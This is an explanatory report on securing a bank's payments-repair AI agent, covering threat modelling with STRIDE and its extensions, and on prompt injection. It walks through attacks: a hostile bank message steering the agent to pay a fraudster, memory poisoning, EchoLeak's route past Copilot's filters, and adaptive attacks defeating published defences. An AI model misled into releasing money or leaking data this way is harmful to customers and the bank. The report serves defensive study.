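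These checks suit components whose flaws can be listed and fixed. A library might have a flaw in version 2.3 that version 2.4 corrects, and the bank can use a scanner to find out which version it has. The payments-repair agent's language model differs from its libraries because nobody can list all the sentences that would mislead it, and its supplier cannot reliably remove a weakness with a small patch. The bank can record which model it uses and test it, but it learns much less from this than it learns about a library from a clean scan.

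Security testing then checks the assembled system. MAS asks for a test plan approved in advance and a report of all results signed by the relevant stakeholders. The European Commission requires more testing for more critical business procedures. According to ComplianceForge, New York's Part 500 also calls for annual penetration tests, in which testers try to break in as an attacker would.

Under one EU rule, test environments may hold only anonymised, pseudonymised or randomised production data, unless the relevant function approves real data for a specific test and a limited period. This can make an agent's tests easier than its work in production. In the validation test on 5,000 old payments, for example, replacing each company's name with a random one may turn Norfield Ltd and Norfield Services into Alder Ltd and Quince Services. The original names are similar enough that they could fool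 the agent in production, but the replacements are easy to tell apart. The bank would need substitute names that preserve such similarities, or approval to use the real ones briefly.

Lloyds has red-teamed agents, meaning that its staff tested them with simulated attacks. They used a list of the ten main risks for agentic applications from OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security. One of OWASP's project leaders called this the first use of the list for red-teaming in a production environment. "We did see evidence of agent hijack," Montignani told the conference. Infosecurity Magazine does not report how many cases there were or what the hijacked agents could do, so her remark shows only that the problem occurs in a real bank's systems. Her colleague Manija Poulatova, the bank's director of security engineering and operations, added that human testers cannot keep up with hundreds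 of agent projects. Lloyds is therefore experimenting with automated attack tools.

Whoever signs a test report assumes that a test that passed yesterday will pass tomorrow. This is reasonable for the payments-repair agent's $10,000 check, because the same input runs the same code, but not for the agent's choice of payee, because the model may answer the same case differently on another run and new messages will differ from those in the test.

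### Approval and change control

At the deployment review, the bank decides whether to let the application into production. The approvers look at the threat model, the test report and any open defects, and a named person accepts the residual risk. EU banks must assign responsibility for accepting risks above their tolerance, keep an inventory of accepted risks with the reasons, and review these at least once a year, including whether the reasons still apply.

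For the payments-repair agent, an entry might read: "The agent may release up to 15 wrong payments a day. The payments manager accepts this because a supervisor samples 50 releases daily and the bank recovers most wrong payments." A reviewer can check both reasons a year later, but would have nothing to check if the entry were only "low likelihood".

Lloyds makes this decision collectively. It forms a team from security, compliance and responsible AI for each use case, which does not go live until all accountable owners are satisfied that the risks are under control. This seems better than three separate approvals for an agent whose weaknesses lie between the teams' areas, because the people who know the release tool can talk to the people who tested the model. But the group can still miss those weaknesses if every member checks only their own area and nobody follows a message from its arrival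 to the payment.

There is also no public record of how often Lloyds refuses an agent or what evidence its owners require. The bank started with what Montignani called "low-risk, high-value use cases" in investments, pensions and customer support. An agent that releases money without a clerk would be a harder test of the process.

Deployment review relies on evidence that describes the system that will run, so change control follows it. Every later change needs a record of its purpose, scope, timeline and expected outcome, along with a way to reverse it. The EU rule covers all changes to software, hardware, firmware, systems and security parameters. It requires the people who approve a change to be independent of those who request or make it. Emergency changes can go through a faster procedure, but the bank must document and assess them afterwards. MAS recommends that a change advisory board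 of business and IT managers approve changes after considering the effect on security and stability.

All this works if an application behaves the same until somebody asks to change it. The payments-repair agent saves notes on earlier corrections in its memory. Suppose that after one repair it writes, "Norfield invoices go to the account ending 4471." The note may affect every later payment to either Norfield company, yet nobody has submitted a change request, because no software, hardware or security parameter has changed. The staff who maintain the payments manual can have the same effect by rewording a procedure.

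Reversing a change is also harder. A developer can restore last week's version of the program in minutes, but the notes the agent wrote in the meantime remain unless the bank backs up and restores the agent's memory too.

### Monitoring and retirement

In production, the main records are logs, alerts and incident reports. The operations and security teams usually own them, and the application's owner is accountable for what they show. The European Commission requires banks to log access, changes, system operations and network activity, protect the logs from tampering, and detect logging failures. Banks must also update access rights at least every six months for systems that support critical or important functions.

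Monitoring of this kind relies on misuse looking unusual. An attacker who steals a clerk's password may log in at three in the morning from another country, which an alert can detect. But if a fraudster's message misleads the payments-repair agent, the release looks ordinary in the log. To find the cause, an investigator would need the text the model read and the tool calls it requested. The EU rule does not mention such text, but banks decide which events to log based on the log's purpose, so a bank could include it. The bank would then have to protect a large new store of customers' payment messages.

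The regulation's introductory text also advises banks to supplement logs with reports from other internal functions and outside sources. This is good advice for the payments-repair agent, because the first sign of the Norfield error would probably be a call from the supplier asking why its $4,200 had not arrived.

The lifecycle ends with retirement, when the owner confirms that the application is off and the bank closes its accounts, withdraws its access and securely deletes data it no longer needs. Lloyds's strategy for agents starts with the software packages that engineers download and includes decommissioning. The assumption is that an application can do nothing more once it is off and its access is gone. This assumption holds fairly well for the payments-repair agent, because it can have its own login and the payments it has already sent need no further action from it. The bank still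 has to find and delete the agent's memory, keep the logs it needs for later investigations, and have clerks ready to handle 2,000 failed payments a day. It also has to notify any other teams that have reused the agent.

The supplier may also withdraw the language model before the bank is ready to retire the agent. EU banks already record when a supplier's support for an asset ends, and a model's withdrawal date belongs in the same field.

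### Which assumptions the payments-repair agent meets

The answers in this table apply to the agent as specified, with memory, a payments manual that staff can edit, and messages from other banks in the model's input.

| Stage | What it takes for granted | Does the payments-repair agent meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory and risk rating | The owner can list the application's functions, connections and exposure before it runs | In part: the tools are known, but outsiders' text reaches the model even on a closed network |
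| Security requirements | A tester can say whether the software meets each requirement | In part: yes for limits in code, no for how the model treats a message |
| Threat model | The diagram shows what can influence what, and data does not act as an instruction | No: messages and instructions enter the same input |
| Secure coding and code review | Reviewed code determines behaviour | In part: it determines what each tool does, but not when the agent calls it |
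| Dependency checks | Each component has a version, known flaws and fixes | In part: yes for libraries, no for the language model |
| Security testing | A result in the test environment will hold in production | In part: yes for checks in code, no for the model's choices |
| Deployment review | The evidence describes the system that will run, and the approvers can judge what remains | In part: the evidence is strong for the tools and weaker for the agent's decisions |
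| Change control | Behaviour stays the same until someone requests a change | No: memory and edited documents can alter it without a request |
| Monitoring | Misuse looks different from normal use in the logs | In part: a stolen login may look unusual, but a misled release does not |
| Retirement | Switching off the application and withdrawing its access ends what it can do | Yes, if the bank also deletes the memory and tells any other teams that use the agent |

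## Threat modelling an agent with STRIDE and its extensions

A team can threat-model the payments-repair agent by drawing a diagram of it and using STRIDE to work out how each part could be attacked. Several researchers claim that STRIDE is inadequate for agents and have proposed extensions. Applying STRIDE to this agent is the easiest way to see how much of that claim is right.

### The agent's data-flow diagram

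Suppose the agent's program runs on the bank's servers and calls a language model that a supplier hosts. The diagram then has 18 elements.

| Kind of element | Elements |
|---|---|
| Outside parties | Payments staff; other banks; the bank's payment system |
| Processes | The agent's program; the language model; the six tools |
| Data stores | System prompt; payments manual; memory; messages from other banks; customer records; payment records; log |

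The payment system counts as an outside party because another team runs it. Data crosses trust boundaries in five places:

- Other banks send messages, and a fraudster may have written part of the text.
- Payments staff give the agent tasks and receive cases from it.
- Staff who cannot release payments may still be able to edit the manual.
- The agent's program sends text, including customer data, to the supplier's model.
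- The model's requests reach the tools, one of which releases money.

A team that draws the agent as a single box will leave out the boundary between the model and the release tool. That boundary is probably the most valuable place for a control, because code there can check a request regardless of what led the model to make it.

### One threat and one control for each type

The team considers all six threat types for each element, which makes 108 questions before counting the flows between elements. Most can be answered quickly. The table gives one threat of each type that warrants a control.

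| Type | Threat | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Another program on the bank's network poses as the agent and calls the release tool | The release tool accepts only calls that carry the agent's own credential |
| Tampering | An employee changes a note in the agent's memory, replacing a supplier's account number with their own | Only the agent's program can write to memory, and it signs each note |
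| Repudiation | A clerk denies approving an $18,000 repair, and the log does not separate the clerk's decision from the agent's proposal | The log records both, each under its own login |
| Information disclosure | The agent's program sends a customer's whole record to the model's supplier | The customer-record tool returns only the fields that a repair needs |
| Denial of service | Someone floods the bank with long, malformed messages, and repairs miss the daily cut-off | The program limits the length of messages and each sender's share of the queue |
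| Elevation of privilege | A sentence in a message leads the agent to release $9,000 to a fraudster, who has no authority to release anything | The release tool rejects any account that the customer has not paid before |

A security architect would recognise all of these from conventional systems, apart from the misled release, and they matter just as much for an agent. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025), a review of 198 papers on attacks and defences, concludes that systems built on language models inherit the threats of ordinary software and add new ones. One of its examples is a flaw in the open-source software behind ChatGPT that leaked users' names, email addresses and payment details, and that an attacker could benefit from without misleading the model.

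### Threats that fit the checklist badly

Prompt injection, the attack in the table's last row, fits several STRIDE types. *Bridging AI and Software Security* files the hijacking of an agent's instructions under tampering and information disclosure, whereas the table puts it under elevation of privilege. The choice of type matters because it can lead a team to miss the threat. Someone who checks the other bank's message for tampering will ask whether anyone altered it on the way. The message may be authentic and unaltered but still contain the fraudster's sentence, so the team will correctly answer no and move on without finding the threat.

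Some failures fit none of the STRIDE categories. STRIDE covers violations of security properties, and an authorised program can make a wrong decision without violating any. When the agent pays Norfield Services instead of Norfield Ltd, nobody has posed as anyone else, tampered with data or gained a permission. An agent that corrects a customer's address without approval also fits no category if its login allows the edit.

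An agent can also cause harm by combining permitted actions. The AI Governance Framework from FINOS (2026) describes an agent that chains several authorised calls to reach an outcome that none of them should permit. Suppose the payments-repair agent looks up 500 customers' payment histories, one at a time, and summarises them in a note to a clerk. Each lookup is legitimate, but the clerk now has a file on 500 customers that the bank would never have provided. A reviewer could classify this as information disclosure, but only after thinking of the combination, which an element-by-element checklist does not prompt them to do.

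### Does STRIDE need to know the flows in advance?

The usual argument against STRIDE is about the diagram. Zambare, Thanikella and Liu (2025), in *Securing Agentic AI*, object that STRIDE models every architecture as static and cannot deal with behaviour that emerges as an agent runs. They make the same objection to PASTA, a method that follows an attacker's goals and steps. Set out by premises, the argument runs as follows:

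1. STRIDE finds threats by examining the data flows in a diagram, so a team must know the flows before the system runs.
2. An agent chooses its tool calls, and therefore its data flows, at run time.
3. A diagram that the team draws beforehand is therefore incomplete.
4. STRIDE will miss the threats on the missing flows.

The argument is weakest in the step from the second premise to the third. The payments-repair agent chooses which tool to call, when, and with what arguments, but it can only call tools that its developers have connected. The team can therefore diagram everything the agent could do, rather than only what they expect it to do.

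Seven sources of text reach the model: the system prompt, the task, the manual, memory, other banks' messages, customer records and payment records. The model's output can have four effects outside the model: the agent can propose details, release a payment, send a case to a clerk or save a note. If the team assumes that any source can cause any effect, it has 7 × 4 = 28 pairs to examine, which is perhaps a day's work. One of these pairs is "a message from another bank causes a release", so the team finds the $9,000 fraud without predicting the path the agent takes.

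There are only 28 influences because the team ignores the order of the calls. A typical repair takes at least four calls, and six tools allow 6⁴ = 1,296 sequences of exactly four. At five minutes each, reviewing them would take 108 hours. A seventh tool, such as one that reads and sends email, would raise the number of sequences to 2,401 and the review time to about 200 hours. It would add only one source and one effect, raising the number of influences from 28 to 40.

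However, the diagram does not show the order or number of the agent's calls. It has one arrow from the agent to the release tool, whether the agent releases a payment once, twice or 1,500 times. The team therefore has to ask separately what happens if the agent repeats a call or makes calls in the wrong order. For the payments-repair agent, code in the release tool can prevent many of these errors by refusing a payment that it has already released, or one for which the agent has not yet proposed details.

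The controls also become less selective. Any text might cause a release, so the release tool has to check every payment, including legitimate ones. If 150 of the agent's 1,500 daily releases go to companies the customer has never paid before, the control in the table would send all 150 to clerks, a day's work for three people at 50 cases each. It would still not stop a fraudster who first sells the customer something cheap and receives one genuine payment.

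The reply also depends on narrow tools. If the developers replaced the six tools with one that runs any database command, the team could still draw a complete diagram, but the only effect it showed would be "changes the database", from which a reviewer would learn almost nothing. The diagram also becomes incomplete as soon as someone connects another tool, a change that the Financial Stability Board singled out in its October report.

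So the argument fails for an agent with a short, fixed list of narrow tools, but it is much stronger for a general-purpose agent that can run code or browse the web. It also distracts from a problem that no diagram would fix. The Norfield error travels from the payment records to the release tool along a flow that everyone expected and approved.

### What the extensions add

Some extensions try to fill these gaps by dividing the agent into more parts, some by changing the list of threat types, and some by supplying long lists of known threats.

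MAESTRO, which the Cloud Security Alliance published in 2025, divides an agent into seven layers. The layers below follow the description by Zambare and colleagues, and the questions apply them to the payments-repair agent.

| Layer | What it covers | A question for the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| 1: Foundation models | The language model | Does the model confuse similar company names? |
| 2: Data operations | Data pipelines and storage | Who can change the manual and the memory? |
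| 3: Agent frameworks | Planning and the choice of actions | Can the agent release a payment before it proposes the details? |
| 4: Deployment and infrastructure | Hosting and networks | Can another program reach the release tool? |
| 5: Evaluation and observability | Monitoring and performance logs | Would anyone see a wrong release that succeeded technically? |
| 6: Security and compliance | Access control, privacy and audit | Does the supplier receive more customer data than it needs? |
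| 7: Agent ecosystem | People, other agents and outside systems | Can another team's agent give this one tasks? |

The main benefit is that the team has to examine the components inside the agent. A reviewer lists the threats for each layer and then traces how each threat could spread to other layers. For example, a false note in memory (layer 2) could change the agent's plan (layer 3) and lead it to send a misleading case to a clerk (layer 7).

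Zambare and colleagues then score each threat from 1 to 3 for likelihood, impact and exploitability, and multiply the three. A threat with medium likelihood, high impact and high exploitability scores 2 × 3 × 3 = 18. If a second reviewer rates the likelihood one step lower or higher, the score becomes 9 or 27, so a small disagreement can move a threat from the bottom of the list to the top. Assigning threats to layers is not straightforward either. The paper's two tables list different primary layers for four of its ten threats, including memory manipulation and supply-chain compromise.

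*ASTRIDE* (Bandara, Hass and colleagues, 2025) keeps the six original types and adds a seventh, "A", for attacks specific to AI agents. This category covers prompt injection, poisoned context, unsafe tool calls and subverted reasoning. Reviewers can use it as a reminder to consider these attacks at every element, which would catch the authentic message that passes the tampering check. However, "A" describes the kind of system under attack, while each of the other letters corresponds to a security property. The $9,000 fraud is both an "A" and an elevation of privilege, so teams that count threats by letter may count it twice. ASTRIDE is also a software platform in which AI models read an image of the diagram and propose threats and controls.

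*STRIDE-AI* (Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz, 2026) keeps STRIDE's six categories but redefines each one. (An earlier method from 2021 has the same name.) Spoofing means impersonating a trusted model, tampering means poisoning data or models, and repudiation means losing the records that connect an output to its cause. Information disclosure means model inversion, in which an attacker queries a model repeatedly to recover its training data. Denial of service means exhausting costly computing resources, and elevation of privilege means bypassing the model's safety training.

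A reviewer should add these meanings to the old ones instead of replacing them. The new meaning of spoofing does not cover a program that poses as the payments-repair agent, which threatens the bank more directly than a fake model service does. Model inversion is less urgent for a bank that buys a general model and does not train it on customer data. The method's most useful idea for this agent is the "probabilistic trust boundary", a label the team puts on diagram boundaries where classical, deterministic assumptions do not hold. The boundary between the model and the release tool would get this label.

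OWASP publishes a catalogue of agentic threats and a shorter list, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which Lloyds used for red-teaming. The catalogue suits threat modelling because a reviewer can link each entry to an element of the diagram or record why it does not apply. The Top 10 is useful for planning attack tests. However, a ranking for all industries may not match a bank's priorities, and a list does not show where in a system a threat arises. Zambare and colleagues criticise OWASP's separate list for language-model applications for this second limitation.

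The FINOS AI Governance Framework, a catalogue of risks and mitigations, is the only one of these extensions written for financial firms. It includes references to the EU AI Act, NIST, OWASP and ISO 42001, the standard for managing AI. FINOS (2025) added agentic risks in version 2.0, and the current version 3 dates from 26 October 2026. The entry on tool-chain manipulation includes an attacker making an agent use payment tools with altered beneficiary details, an attack very similar to the $9,000 fraud. Another entry covers agents that bypass approval steps or the separation of duties.

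The framework also covers risks outside security, including inaccurate outputs, models that answer the same input differently, and suppliers that change a model without notice. The Norfield error, which no STRIDE category covers, would fit under inaccurate outputs. A reviewer uses the framework's own method to identify the relevant risks, then takes the matching mitigations as candidate requirements. FINOS's *governance as code* adds a taxonomy that classifies systems by type of AI, architecture and data handling, so that the controls suit what a system does. The scenarios are mostly hypothetical, however, and the descriptions of the agentic risks do not include the frequency of such attacks.

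A bank does not need all of these methods. Poisoned memory or context, for example, appears in both ASTRIDE and the MAESTRO study, and a team that used every method would spend much of its time removing duplicates. For the payments-repair agent, a sensible choice is to apply STRIDE to the 28 possible influences and then use the FINOS catalogue, because the catalogue covers errors as well as attacks and already has the references auditors will want.

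### Evidence that the extended methods work better

That recommendation is based on reasoning about one example, because there is little published evidence on whether an extended method finds real threats that plain STRIDE misses, or whether fixing them reduces harm. None of the studies of ASTRIDE, STRIDE-AI and MAESTRO compares its method with plain STRIDE on the same agent.

Bandara and colleagues come closest to testing whether their method finds more threats. They trained three models that can read images on about 1,200 synthetic records that pair system diagrams with threats. When a user submits a diagram, each model proposes threats and a fourth model merges the three lists. Before training, one model found only prompt injection in an example diagram. Afterwards, it also found poisoned context and an unsafe tool call.

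Two more threats in one diagram could be a real improvement, or the model could have learned to repeat the kinds of threats in its training records. Measuring accuracy on diagrams the models had not seen would show which. Bandara and colleagues set aside about 200 records, a sixth of the total, for testing, but report no accuracy figure for them. They report that the models' error was consistently higher on validation records than on training records, and acknowledge signs of overfitting, meaning that a model has learned its examples too closely to do as well on new ones. Their claim of significantly better threat identification goes well beyond this evidence.

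Zambare and colleagues built an agent that monitors a computer network and staged two attacks on it. In one, they replayed denial-of-service traffic at 10,000 packets a second, and the time between the agent's dashboard updates grew from the usual seven or eight seconds to more than 13. Another passage in the paper gives the slowdown as about 13 times, which would be far worse. In the other attack, they inserted 20 false records of severe attacks into the agent's memory file. The agent responded by capturing network traffic for much longer, which produced huge files and slowed its detection.

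A team could easily find both attacks with plain STRIDE, because flooding a system is denial of service and altering a stored file is tampering. The experiment shows that these threats are real for an agent, but it gives no reason to think a team needs seven layers to find them. It also casts some doubt on the scores. Zambare and colleagues gave knowledge-base poisoning, the category of their memory attack, the lowest rating for exploitability and a total of 9, tied for the lowest of the ten threats, but after staging the attack they called it low-effort and high-impact. They proposed defences for every layer but tested none of them.

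STRIDE-AI reports the best-looking result, a drop in the attack success rate from about 80% to 15%. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz tested a chatbot that answered questions about a fictional company's products and read customers' emails. They wrote 50 hostile prompts, ten for each of five kinds of attack, and ran each one three times. Two reviewers judged an attack successful if the chatbot left its role, revealed its instructions or produced prohibited content. The success rate fell after the researchers stripped markup from retrieved documents and put markers around each email to show the model that it was data.

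This is a large fall, and the fixes take little effort. But the result supports the fixes more than the method that led to them, because both fixes are general defences against prompt injection that a team with an ordinary checklist might also have chosen. The study had no comparison team and covers one small model in one sandbox.

The rate for direct attacks, in which the user types the hostile text, fell from 70% to 10%, although neither fix as described affects what a user types. Some of the rates cannot be exact, since 85% of 30 runs is 25.5. The researchers may have rounded them.

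Even if the 15% figure is accurate, it is far too high for an agent that releases money. A fraudster who sent the payments-repair agent ten messages, each with an independent 15% chance of success, would have about an 80% chance of succeeding at least once. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz rate the remaining risk as medium and accept that no current mitigation fully removes prompt injection.

*Bridging AI and Software Security* compares two ways of connecting tools to an agent, using 3,250 attack scenarios in finance and healthcare across seven language models. In function calling, the tools run in the same security context as the agent, while in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard, they run on a separate server. Attacks succeeded 73.5% of the time against function calling and 62.59% against MCP. Function calling was more exposed to conventional software attacks, and MCP to attacks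 on the model itself. The agents ran with default settings and no added security, so the success rates against a bank's own agents could be much lower.

The comparison is a reason to include the connection method in the threat model diagram, since it changes which threats matter most. The researchers also sorted nine agent threats into STRIDE's six types, placing some threats in two types. This is evidence that STRIDE can cover some attacks on agents, though all nine threats involve an attacker, unlike the Norfield error.

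In the study, five-step attacks succeeded 91% to 96% of the time, which suggests that a team should examine combinations of threats as well as single ones. That is probably good advice, but the figures are hard to interpret. The researchers' own model of an attack chain multiplies the success rates of its steps, because each step can start only if the one before it succeeded. Under that model, a chain can never succeed more often than its first step alone. Yet in one configuration the measured rate rose from 35% for one step to 95% for five. The longer scenarios may have contained stronger attacks, or the AI model used to judge the results may have counted partial successes.

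A bank could get better evidence by comparing the methods on its own agents. It could give the payments-repair agent's specification to two equally experienced teams, one using STRIDE alone and the other using STRIDE with the FINOS catalogue. Testers who had seen neither threat model would then attack the agent in a test environment, and the bank would count how many of the successful attacks each team had predicted. A difference of two or three attacks could easily be due to chance, so the bank would have to repeat the comparison on several agents before making an extended method compulsory.

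## Trust boundaries when data can act as instructions

A team threat-modelling the payments-repair agent should find, whichever method it uses, that a message from another bank can trigger the release of a payment. This is harder to prevent than to find, because the usual ways of securing a trust boundary do not work on text that a language model reads.

### Why a database can separate data from instructions and a model cannot

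Ordinary software protects a trust boundary by validating incoming data, for example by rejecting a payment whose amount is not a positive number. It also keeps that data separate from code, so that nothing an outsider sends can run as a command.

A bank application might let clerks search for customers by surname, and build its database command by pasting in whatever the clerk types. Someone who types a fragment of SQL, the language of database commands, could make the database return every customer's record. This attack is called SQL injection. Developers prevent it with a parameterised query, which gives the database a fixed command with a placeholder and supplies the surname separately. The database then treats whatever was typed only as a surname to search for, so the input cannot change what the command does. This works for every input, including those nobody has thought of, and a reviewer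 can confirm it by reading the code.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, David C argues that comparing the two attacks is dangerous because they differ in kind, although they look similar. A language model has no separate slot for data. It receives the bank's instructions and an outsider's text as one sequence of tokens (words or parts of words) and predicts the next token from all of them. Developers can label the outsider's text as data or train the model to prioritise the system prompt. Both measures make the model less likely to follow an injected instruction, but the injected text still influences the prediction. David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, concludes that prompt injection may never have a fix as complete as the one for SQL injection.

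He is right to say "may", because his argument concerns current models and does not rule out a future design that separates instructions from data. A bank approving an agent now cannot count on such a design. He recommends treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a privileged program that a less privileged person tricks into acting for them. He adds that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

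He also cites a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A stranger who writes to the bank cannot release payments, so a model that has read the stranger's message should not be able to either. The payments-repair agent breaks this rule whenever it reads another bank's message and then releases a payment.

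### A hostile message in the payments-repair agent

A correspondent bank handles payments on another bank's behalf, often in another country. Suppose a fraudster gets such a bank to send a message about a failed $9,000 payment, and the message's free-text field contains wording the fraudster chose.

1. The message arrives at the bank's gateway, which verifies the sender and the format. Both are genuine.
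2. The gateway stores it with the other banks' messages. A malware scan finds nothing, because the message contains only ordinary sentences.
3. The agent starts work on the failed payment and calls the tool that reads messages. The agent's program adds the text to the model's input, alongside the system prompt.
4. The text misleads the model, which proposes the fraudster's account number as the correction.
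5. The model requests a release. The release tool checks the agent's credential and the amount, and both pass.
6. The payment system sends $9,000 to the fraudster.

The bank checks the message at steps 1 and 2, but the text becomes dangerous only at step 3, when the agent reads it from one of the bank's own data stores. By step 5 the request comes from a trusted program, and nothing in it shows that a stranger supplied the account number. A rule against paying accounts that the customer has never paid would stop this release, unless the customer had already paid the fraudster's account for an earlier purchase.

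### Why "internal only" is not a trust level

If the inventory lists the agent as "internal only", that label describes who can log in to it but not whose words can reach the model. Outsiders' words can reach the model through at least four of the agent's seven sources of text. The most obvious source is messages from other banks. Payment records contain references that payers typed, and customer records contain names and addresses that customers supplied. Memory contains notes that the agent wrote after reading the other three.

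Bank staff write the remaining sources, which are the system prompt, the manual and the task. But the task could include an attacker's instructions if a clerk pastes in part of a customer's email, and a poisoned tool description from a supplier could also introduce them. The bank should therefore trust the agent's requests only as much as it trusts the least trusted author of any text the model has processed.

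Memory poisoning is an attack in which injected text changes what an agent stores, so that the effect outlasts the session in which the agent read it. For example, a hostile message might lead the payments-repair agent to note that a supplier has changed banks. Even if the bank deleted the message an hour later, the agent would still use the note next month on another customer's payment. Signing notes protects against an employee who edits the memory, but not against this attack, because the agent's own program would sign the false note. A better control is to store each note's source with it and prevent the agent from taking account numbers from notes that came from outside messages.

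*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a related attack on agents that keep their context from one task to the next. Injected text could tell such an agent to wait until it receives a task with the tools the attacker needs.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their organisation's emails, files and chats. Only employees can use it, so a bank could easily have listed it as an internal application. In January 2025, Aim Security's research arm, Aim Labs, found that an outsider could make it leak data by sending an employee a single email. Aim Labs named the flaw EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711).

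*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) is the researchers' own account of an attack that could expose anything in the model's context, including the chat history and any files or messages that Copilot had fetched for the employee. An outsider sent the employee an email. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, it could retrieve that email along with internal documents. The email led the model to put confidential details into a web address in its answer. The employee's browser loaded that address automatically, so the employee did not have to click on anything.

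*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) explains how the attack got past three controls. A classifier meant to detect injected instructions missed the email, which read like ordinary business correspondence. A filter meant to remove external links from answers did not recognise every way of writing a link. The browser loaded content only from approved sites, but one of them was a Microsoft service that forwarded the request to the attacker.

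Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and published an advisory on 11 June. Customers did not have to do anything, and Ravia believes that no setting could have protected them beforehand. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* gives the severity score as 9.3 out of 10 and reports Microsoft's statement that nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild. The statement is plausible, because the leaked data would have passed through a Microsoft service whose records the company could search, but outsiders cannot verify it.

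Since EchoLeak, Microsoft has disclosed another such flaw, CVE-2026-42824, a command-injection flaw that could let an unauthorised attacker obtain information from Copilot. Microsoft says it has fully mitigated this one too. EchoLeak only allowed an attacker to extract data, but a similar flaw in the payments-repair agent could also let an attacker send money out.

### How often attacks succeed

AgentDojo, released in 2024, is a test environment for prompt injection. It gives an agent working tools and a user's task, and places hostile text where outsiders could plausibly put it. Code then checks the simulated accounts and mailboxes to see whether the agent completed the task and whether the attacker achieved their goal. The banking part has 11 tools, 16 user tasks, such as paying a bill from a file, and 9 attacker goals, such as sending as much money as possible to the attacker. Pairing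 every task with every goal gives 144 combinations. The first version had 629 combinations across banking, travel, office work and team chat, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports that there are now over 900.

In 2024, attacks using one standard wording succeeded in 47.7% of cases against GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model. More capable models tended to be easier to attack, perhaps because weaker ones often failed at the attacker's task too. One of the most effective defences made the model choose its tools before it read any outside text, and attacks then succeeded 7.5% of the time. This defence helps when the user's task needs only tools that read data and the attack needs a tool that acts. However, in 17% of the combinations of task and attack, the tools needed for the task were also enough for the attack. The payments-repair agent has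 this problem because it needs the release tool to do its job.

A fraudster can keep rewording an attack until it works. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapt in this way. In one automated method, a model proposes hostile texts, a program scores how well each one works, and the model revises the best. The study also included a competition with more than 500 human participants. Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

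Spotlighting marks off text so that the model can tell data from instructions. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded against it about 1% of the time, but attacks adapted to the defence succeeded more than 95% of the time. Adapted attacks also raised the success rate against MetaSecAlign, which trains the model to resist injected instructions, from 2% to 96%. Of four detectors that flag hostile text, three missed these attacks more than 90% of the time and the fourth missed them 71% of the time. The markers that Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz put around emails are a form of spotlighting. Their 15% attack success rate was measured with fixed prompts, so a determined attacker would probably succeed much more often.

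The attackers had generous conditions, including large computing budgets and, when attacking detectors, a confidence score after each attempt. Someone attacking the payments-repair agent might learn only whether the money arrived. But on a selected subset of scenarios, the human participants, some with limited information and feedback, collectively succeeded in every scenario, while the automated search succeeded in 69%.

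### Limiting what injected text can cause

All 12 defences are designed to detect hostile text or make the model resist it. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) instead assumes that the model can be fooled. Its principle is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects. The paper proposes six patterns for applying this principle.

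| Pattern | How it works | What hostile text in a message or document can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Nothing, because the model does not read it |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its tool calls before it reads outside text | Change the values in those calls |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Falsify the answer for that document |
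| Dual LLM | A planner has tools but never reads outside text; a reader has no tools and returns answers that the planner cannot see | Change the content of an answer |
| Code-then-execute | The planner writes a program that calls tools and readers | Change values that the program uses |
| Context-minimisation | The agent's program removes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | Influence the reply, because this pattern targets hostile users |

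CaMeL, which Debenedetti and other researchers at Google and ETH Zurich introduced in 2025, combines several of these ideas. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), CaMeL's planner reads only the user's request and writes a program in restricted Python. A reader without access to tools extracts facts from outside text. The interpreter that runs the program labels each value with its sources and who may read it, and a policy can block a tool call based on those labels. For example, a bank could forbid any transfer whose payee came from an outside message.

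Separating planning from reading stops hostile text from changing which actions the agent can take, but *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) points out that the text can still change the values in those actions. The labels are meant to catch those changes.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports a rerun of CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks with MiMo-v2.5 and GPT-5.2, which is no longer OpenAI's newest model. The researchers ran each of the 16 tasks three times without attacks, then ran the attacks.

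| Model | Label policy | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks blocked, of completed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Off | 32 of 48 (66.7%) | 239 of 240 |
| GPT-5.2 | On | 18 of 48 (37.5%) | 231 of 231 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | Off | 34 of 48 (70.8%) | 378 of 382 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | On | 18 of 48 (37.5%) | 357 of 357 |

The split alone blocked almost every attack. In 97 of the 144 combinations, the attack needed an action that the plan for the user's task would never contain. The label policy stopped the few remaining attacks, but it also blocked nearly half of the tasks the agent could otherwise complete. These figures are rough because many attack runs did not finish and there were only 16 different tasks, which gives the 37.5% figure a margin of about 27 percentage points either way. The attacks came from AgentDojo and were not designed to defeat CaMeL.

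*SPA* (2026), which tests another system that tracks where data came from, found a similar drop in completed tasks across all of AgentDojo. Tracking reduced successful attacks from four, all in banking, to none in 949 runs, but it also reduced the share of tasks completed from 53% to 29%. When the system rejected a plan, it was usually because the plan would have passed outside text to a sensitive tool.

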